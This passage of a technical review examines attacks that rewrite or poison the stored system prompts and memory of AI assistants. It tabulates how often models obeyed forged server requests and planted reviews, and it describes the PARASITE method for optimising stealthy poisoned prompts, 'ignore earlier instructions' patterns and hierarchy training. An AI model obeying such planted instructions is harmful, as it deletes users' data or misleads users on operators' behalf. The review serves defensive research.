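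Cross-site request forgery differs from the other attacks in the list because the hostile request can reach its target without involving a model. In the constructed scenario, a user logged in to an AI browser visits a malicious page, which makes the browser send a request to the assistant's memory service. The browser automatically attaches the user's login cookie. If the service doesn't check where the request came from, it saves the attacker's text as a memory, in this example a false statement about which digital wallet an institution uses for payments. The model reads it days later, when the user asks how to pay.

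Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did not test this scenario, but they name agent configuration as another possible target, which would include a prompt record. On a platform with an administration page for editing prompts, the victim would be an administrator, and a single forged request could change the instructions for every user. The usual protections for web forms, such as a secret token that the malicious page can't guess, would block that request. Training the model to resist prompt injection would not help, because the model plays no part in the write.

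### TicketOracle's forged requests

The experiment in the same study concerns server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address that the attacker cannot reach directly. TicketOracle is a test application whose assistant answers questions about concerts and has one tool, which fetches a web address. The server that runs TicketOracle also runs an administrative service that can list or delete users but accepts requests only from the server itself.

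In the four direct scenarios, the attacker asked the assistant to test whether a network port was open, to fetch users' personal details, to visit an address that deletes a user, or to visit one that makes a change but returns nothing. In the fifth, the attacker planted the request in a concert review. Each scenario ran ten times on each model in April 2026, and the table shows how many attempts succeeded.

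| Model | Port test | Personal details | Deletion | Change with no reply | Planted review | Planted review, with address rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
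| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures count server-side requests, not database writes. A deletion attempt counted as a success if the assistant contacted the address and reported the response. The researchers did not check the user table to score attempts, and the models never wrote any SQL. Still, five of the seven models sent a request to delete a user in all ten attempts, so an administrative service that could edit prompts would have been exposed in the same way.

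The ten attempts took place one after another in a single conversation, so each could influence the next. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, refused more briefly each time. Ten successes in a row are therefore weaker evidence than ten successes in separate conversations.

The "address rule" in the last column is a list of permitted addresses in the system prompt, with an instruction to refuse all others. It stopped every direct attack, but Llama followed the planted review in all ten attempts, up from six without the rule. The researchers conclude that the rule amplified the attack. However, they also changed the review, adding a false announcement that the permitted list now included the administrative address. The new wording could explain the increase, so the result shows only that the rule failed to protect Llama. If the application's code had checked each address, the announcement would have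 had no effect.

### Whether the SQL attacks still work

The job-board results are for models from 2023, and attempts to update them are incomplete. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), a magazine article, restates the earlier results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried techniques similar to the Lisbon group's on newer models without success, but they give no figures, did not try to improve the prompts, and leave SQL injection in TicketOracle to future work.

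Their example of a pattern that no longer works is a simple instruction to ignore earlier instructions. GPT-3.5 had already resisted that on the job board once the template forbade changes, and the successful attack used a forged record of earlier steps. Newer models may not resist such a forgery, since Ye and colleagues found that injections are far more effective when they imitate a trusted role.

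Broader tests suggest the danger remains. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 14 attack techniques on six systems that answer business questions by running queries and code, including the commercial services Databricks Genie and BigQuery, and found substantial vulnerabilities. In one example, an attacker plants a file saying that all revenue figures need multiplying by 1.5, and the agent reports an inflated total, although the figures in the database don't change. Wang and colleagues also warn about agents that connect through a shared account with more rights than the person asking. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into queries, still lists SQL injection and prompt injection as threats and recommends read-only execution.

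In their magazine article, Pedro and colleagues write that public accounts of customers' databases being deleted this way "remain rare", and suggest this is because companies disclose little and the technology is new. The attacks themselves may also be uncommon. The article cites three catalogued flaws in popular frameworks, so the weakness also exists outside the researchers' own test applications.

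### When the same request would reach a prompt table

None of the experiments on the job board, Pandora or TicketOracle targeted a table of system prompts. The job-board attacks are strong evidence that a stranger's prompt can cause database writes that the operator has forbidden. They support only by inference the claim that such a prompt could change a stored system prompt. The chatbot's role could change every table, so PostgreSQL would have accepted an update to a prompt table in the same database. Nobody tested whether the models would have been less likely to attempt that update, but they had followed the more conspicuous command to delete all the users.

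Suppose the online shop keeps orders, customer notes and system prompts in three tables of one PostgreSQL database. A customer gets the assistant's model to write an UPDATE that adds a sentence to every system prompt. The following cases differ only in the database role that runs this command.

| What the role may do | What happens to the prompt table | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
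| Read and change every table | The database adds the sentence to every prompt | Change orders and notes as well |
| Read and change only customer notes | The database refuses the command | Plant text in the notes for the model to read later |
| Read every table but change none | The database refuses the command | Read the system prompts |

The one-table role protects the prompts only if they are in a different table. A developer might store them in a general settings table next to customers' language preferences and let the assistant update that table to save a preference. The attacker's command would then succeed. Pedro and colleagues describe database permissions as applying only to whole tables, but PostgreSQL can also limit them to particular columns or, with row-level security, to particular rows. Either feature could protect the prompts, though a separate table is simpler to check.

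Permission to add rows can be as dangerous as permission to change them. If the application keeps every version of a prompt and loads the newest, an attacker who can insert a row can replace the prompt without changing the old one. A stored function that runs with its owner's permissions can also let a read-only role write data.

Even a correctly configured read-only role restricts only the chatbot's connection. In the Lisbon group's design, the rest of the application keeps a second connection with full rights, because staff still have to edit records. An attacker who exploited a flaw like the one reported in Lilli, or forged a request to the page where administrators edit prompts, would use that second connection and could still change the prompt table.

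## Experiments on what a changed system prompt does

Changing a stored system prompt helps an attacker only if the model follows the new text. Researchers can test this without breaking into a system by loading a hostile system prompt and comparing the model's answers with those it gives under an ordinary one. These experiments assume write access, so they provide evidence only about the third link.

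### Guo and Cai's study and its definition

In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Guo and Cai (2025) argue that research on attacks against language models has focused on hostile user prompts and neglected the system prompt. They assume an attacker who can already change the system prompt.

The second version of their study tests three ways of poisoning a prompt on four models and compares accuracy before and after. Poisoning made the models less accurate at tasks such as mathematics and coding, though it affected GPT-3.5 less than the others. The effect persisted over 500 turns and under chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to reason step by step. The chain-of-thought result is unsurprising, because the reasoning starts from the same poisoned instructions.

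The study includes no experiment with retrieval, so it does not show whether genuine documents would correct a poisoned assistant. This matters for a system like Lilli, which bases its answers on retrieved passages.

Guo and Cai also give a formal definition. Let f(p, x) be the model's output for system prompt p and user input x. In essence, changing p to p′ counts as poisoning if there is some set of inputs X for which the outputs differ:

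f(p′, x) ≠ f(p, x) for x in X.

The definition covers every successful attack, but it also covers routine maintenance. If the online shop corrects its returns period from 14 days to 30, customers who ask about returns get a different answer, so the correction counts as poisoning. A friendlier greeting would count too. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so even an unchanged prompt can produce different answers to the same question.

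A better definition would require that the change was unauthorised. It would also specify which questions the attacker wants to affect and what answers he wants the model to give. Harm needs a separate condition, because the injection that made OpenClaw write in capital letters worked as intended but did not hurt anyone, whereas a fraudulent payment link would.

It is better to report the breadth of an attack's effect as a number than to set a threshold for it. That number could be the share of real conversations that contain a targeted question. An attack that affects only a few questions can still be serious, for example if those questions are about where to send payments.

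### False answers to chosen questions

In *PARASITE*, Pham and Le (2025) tested whether a system prompt could make a model answer one target question falsely without affecting its answers to ordinary questions. In their scenario, an attacker uploads a prompt, such as one for a history tutor, to a public marketplace, and a user downloads it. The prompt arrives by download instead of through a database write, but the model receives it in the same position as a changed prompt record.

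Their program writes the prompt in two stages:

1. A language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. The program rewards each version for correct answers to ordinary questions and penalises it whenever the model fails to give the attacker's answer to a target question.
2. The program ranks the words of the best version by their influence on the result. It then tries small changes to the most influential ones, such as a typing error or a synonym, and keeps those that help.

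The attacker has to be able to query the model but needs no access to its internals. The cost is about $2 per target.

In their first test, Pham and Le tried to make models answer a target question wrongly, without requiring a particular wrong answer. They used trivia questions that each model could already answer, 100 for each open model and ten for each of the two OpenAI models. They built each prompt using ten rewordings of the target question and 20 ordinary questions, then tested it on 100 new rewordings and 1,000 new ordinary questions. The scores below measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, with 100 as a perfect match.

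| Model | Target questions, handwritten prompt | Target questions, poisoned prompt | Ordinary questions, handwritten prompt | Ordinary questions, poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.28 | 52.44 | 68.22 | 71.44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.55 | 69.47 | 69.15 | 61.00 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 100.00 | 28.15 | 52.11 | 43.99 |
| Llama 2 13B | 96.50 | 32.66 | 85.00 | 66.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.47 | 34.94 | 56.74 | 50.31 |
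| Llama 2 7B | 54.00 | 33.36 | 73.09 | 63.84 |

The attack nearly halved GPT-4o-mini's score on target questions without lowering its score on the others. Llama 2 13B lost 18 points on the other questions. An operator who tested the assistant regularly would probably notice a drop that large, although Pham and Le describe the damage to ordinary answers as minimal. The result for Llama 2 7B is hard to interpret because the model scored only 54 on the target questions before the attack, even though it was supposed to know the answers.

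Such an attack is harder to notice when it affects fewer conversations. If 3 per cent of the shop's conversations contained a target question, a 47-point fall in those conversations would lower the overall average by only 1.4 points. An operator watching the average could easily mistake this for ordinary variation.

In the second test, the attacker wanted the model to give a particular false answer to questions on topics such as politics, health and conspiracy theories. Pham and Le built the prompts using questions with two options, then also asked the model to answer in its own words. On the two-option questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 73.03 for giving the attacker's answer under their prompts, compared with 41.52 under a handwritten prompt. When it answered in its own words, the scores were 62.18 and 58.55.

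Pham and Le conclude that the attack alters the model's reasoning about the subject itself. For Qwen, however, most of the advantage over the handwritten prompt disappeared when the format changed. DeepSeek 7B kept a large advantage, 56.25 against 0.18, but its handwritten prompt also scored only 1.00 on ordinary questions, which makes that prompt a poor baseline.

Several automated filters, including one that used GPT-5 as a judge, each flagged fewer than 7 per cent of the poisoned prompts, though GPT-5 flagged about 81 per cent of the prompts from a rival method that produces gibberish. Correcting the typing errors didn't help much either. On DeepSeek 7B, with two options, it reduced the score for false answers only from 58.9 to 55.8.

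These checks suit a marketplace, where the person downloading a prompt has nothing to compare it with. An operator who has kept the approved wording of a prompt record can compare it with the current text, which would reveal a subtle one-word change as clearly as an obvious one.

### How models learn to rank instructions

The effect of a changed record also depends on how much weight the model gives its system prompt. Developers increasingly train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority for instructions that conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes following this hierarchy from instruction following, meaning whether a model carries out a given instruction at all.

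*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the order of priority that OpenAI gives to instructions. (This Guo is not the one who worked with Cai.) OpenAI's own system message comes first, followed by the application developer's message, the user's message and tool results. An operator's stored system prompt would normally go in the developer's message.

They state the rule as a process of elimination. It starts with every possible reply, a set called B₀. Each source, in order of priority, then allows some set of replies Cᵢ:

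- If any of the remaining replies satisfy the new instruction, the model keeps only those, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ.
- If none do, the model ignores the new instruction, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the shop's system prompt forbids refunds above $50 without a receipt. A customer who asks for a short answer gets one, because the model can answer briefly and still enforce the limit. If he demands a $200 refund without a receipt, the model can't follow both instructions and should ignore the demand.

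To teach this rule, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a certain word. A second model wrote messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini fail, and a short program scored each reply. The table compares GPT-5-Mini before and after this training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
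| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |

The human attackers could refine their attempts and earned a bounty for success, so their result is the most realistic of these. Adding a second model to check the replies lowered their success rate further, to 7.1 per cent. But when Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished model, the attacker's success rate rose during training, so the perfect score in the table does not guarantee that the model will resist new attacks. OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, partly with data that outsiders can't inspect.

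*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models system prompts and user messages that conflicted on matters such as formatting, word choice and style. Some models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others showed no preference for either. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the preference for the system prompt grew with model size. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user.

An operator can't easily make up for missing training by explaining the instruction hierarchy in the prompt. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that doing so helped little on IHEval, a 2025 benchmark. On another benchmark, Control Illusion, models responded more to socially framed claims of authority than to the intended hierarchy.

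### What obedience does for an attacker

The more reliably a model obeys its system prompt, the harder the prompt is to override and the more an attacker can achieve by changing the stored prompt. This is an inference from how the hierarchy works, because none of these studies trained a model to follow the hierarchy and then gave it a poisoned prompt.

The rule ranks instructions by their position, not by who wrote them. If an attacker rewrites the stored prompt, the attacker's instructions get the operator's priority, and a model trained to follow the rule perfectly will follow them over any conflicting user request.

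Scores for conflicts between developer and user give a rough idea of the size of the effect. GPT-5-Mini followed the developer's instruction in 83 per cent of these conflicts before training and 95 per cent after, so the user's instruction prevailed in 17 per cent before and 5 per cent after. If the model obeyed a planted instruction as often as a genuine one, training would raise the planted instruction's success rate from 83 to 95 per cent too. Training would therefore make overrides much rarer while adding a smaller amount to the power of a changed record. This makes training worthwhile for most operators, but it also makes protecting the record more important.

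The calculation covers only conflicts between instructions, and a planted instruction may not conflict with the user's request. For example, a hidden instruction to favour one company is compatible with a customer's question about which supplier is best, so even a model without a reliable instruction hierarchy might follow it. In such cases, the model's ordinary instruction following matters more than how it ranks instructions.

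Two results fit the inference that better instruction following could help an attacker who changes the system prompt. When Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system prompt, the model trained on the instruction hierarchy behaved unsafely in 0.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.6 per cent for the original model. The training had made the model follow the policy more closely, and it might make it follow a hostile prompt more closely too. Pham and Le found that, among Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones better preserved their ordinary answers under a poisoned prompt, which would help an attacker stay unnoticed. They attribute the difference to better instruction following.

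The comparison between older and newer models is less clear. Guo and Cai found GPT-3.5 less affected than the other models they tested, which fits the inference. In Pham and Le's trivia test, GPT-3.5 Turbo also lost fewer points than GPT-4o-mini. But when the attacker wanted a particular false answer in the model's own words, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 84.00 and GPT-4o-mini 52.50. Each OpenAI model was tested on only ten target questions, and the models differ in much more than obedience, so these results can't settle the question.

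A second model that checks replies may not help if it relies on the same system prompt. Guo and colleagues gave their checking model the hierarchy and the whole conversation, including the system prompt. If an intruder had already changed that prompt, the checker would probably approve any reply that obeyed it, and might reject one that didn't.

### How far a provider's training limits a hostile prompt

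A model's provider can place its own rules above the operator's. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a five-level hierarchy in which platform rules outrank the developer's system prompt. A model that followed this hierarchy perfectly would refuse a planted instruction to help with fraud if the platform rules forbade such help.

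Existing results don't measure how well this would work. The closest test in Guo and colleagues' study set OpenAI's system message against the developer's message, and robustness stayed at 86 per cent after training. The same training raised the developer's success against the user by 12 points. At least on this internal test, it therefore strengthened the developer level, where a changed record would sit, but not the system level above it. The instructions in these conflicts weren't necessarily dangerous, so the remaining 14 per cent is not an estimate of how often a hostile system prompt would defeat safety training.

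Pham and Le excluded explicitly harmful requests, such as instructions for making a bomb, and studied false answers to questions that look harmless. Neither they nor Guo and colleagues examined how often a provider's safety training stops a hostile system prompt. In the reported cases, Claude Code resisted the injection by Haiou's developer but followed Cisco's poisoned memory files.

Safety training probably limits some of the harms CodeWall predicted at McKinsey more than others. A language model may recognise a planted order to send confidential data to a stranger as dangerous. It is less likely to recognise that a changed growth assumption in a financial model is false, because operators legitimately give their assistants such assumptions. The language model would need an independent source for the correct figure and a reason to trust that source over its own system prompt.

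### Whether users notice

Pham and Le did not test whether people notice their poisoned prompts. The low detection rate among automated filters is weak evidence of whether users would, because the filters examined the prompt itself and users see only the answers.

*Power of Words* (2025) studied chatbots that used various conversational styles to draw out private information. Users failed to detect the manipulation and often took the tactics for signs of a capable and friendly assistant. One participant thought the chatbot asked for more information to help better. Many honest assistants also ask follow-up questions, so users had little reason to be suspicious.

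False advice gives users a different kind of clue, because they may already know the right answer. For *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), researchers told 15 people that they were testing a new chatbot for computer security. Each person received advice from a good version and a bad one on passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, encryption and screen locks, and the researchers examined what they did afterwards. The title quotes a participant, whose remark suggests that someone can recognise bad advice and follow it anyway. The study is too small to show reliably how often users in general do this. The participants also had no earlier experience with the chatbot to compare against, unlike consultants who use the same assistant every day.

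*Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025) found that manipulation worked better when the malicious agent could plan it. An agent without a plan tended to contradict the user's goals openly and met more resistance. The experiment used models to simulate the users, and they may be easier or harder to fool than real people.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) offers a better design for measuring the effect on people. Its experiment had five groups, four of which had some version of a tool that warns about manipulation. It recorded separately whether participants flagged a suspicious reply and whether that reply changed their decision. To test a changed prompt record the same way, researchers could let people use an honest assistant for several weeks, alter one sentence of its system prompt for half of them, and compare the two groups' decisions and complaints. Counting only complaints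 would miss people who followed the altered advice without suspecting anything.
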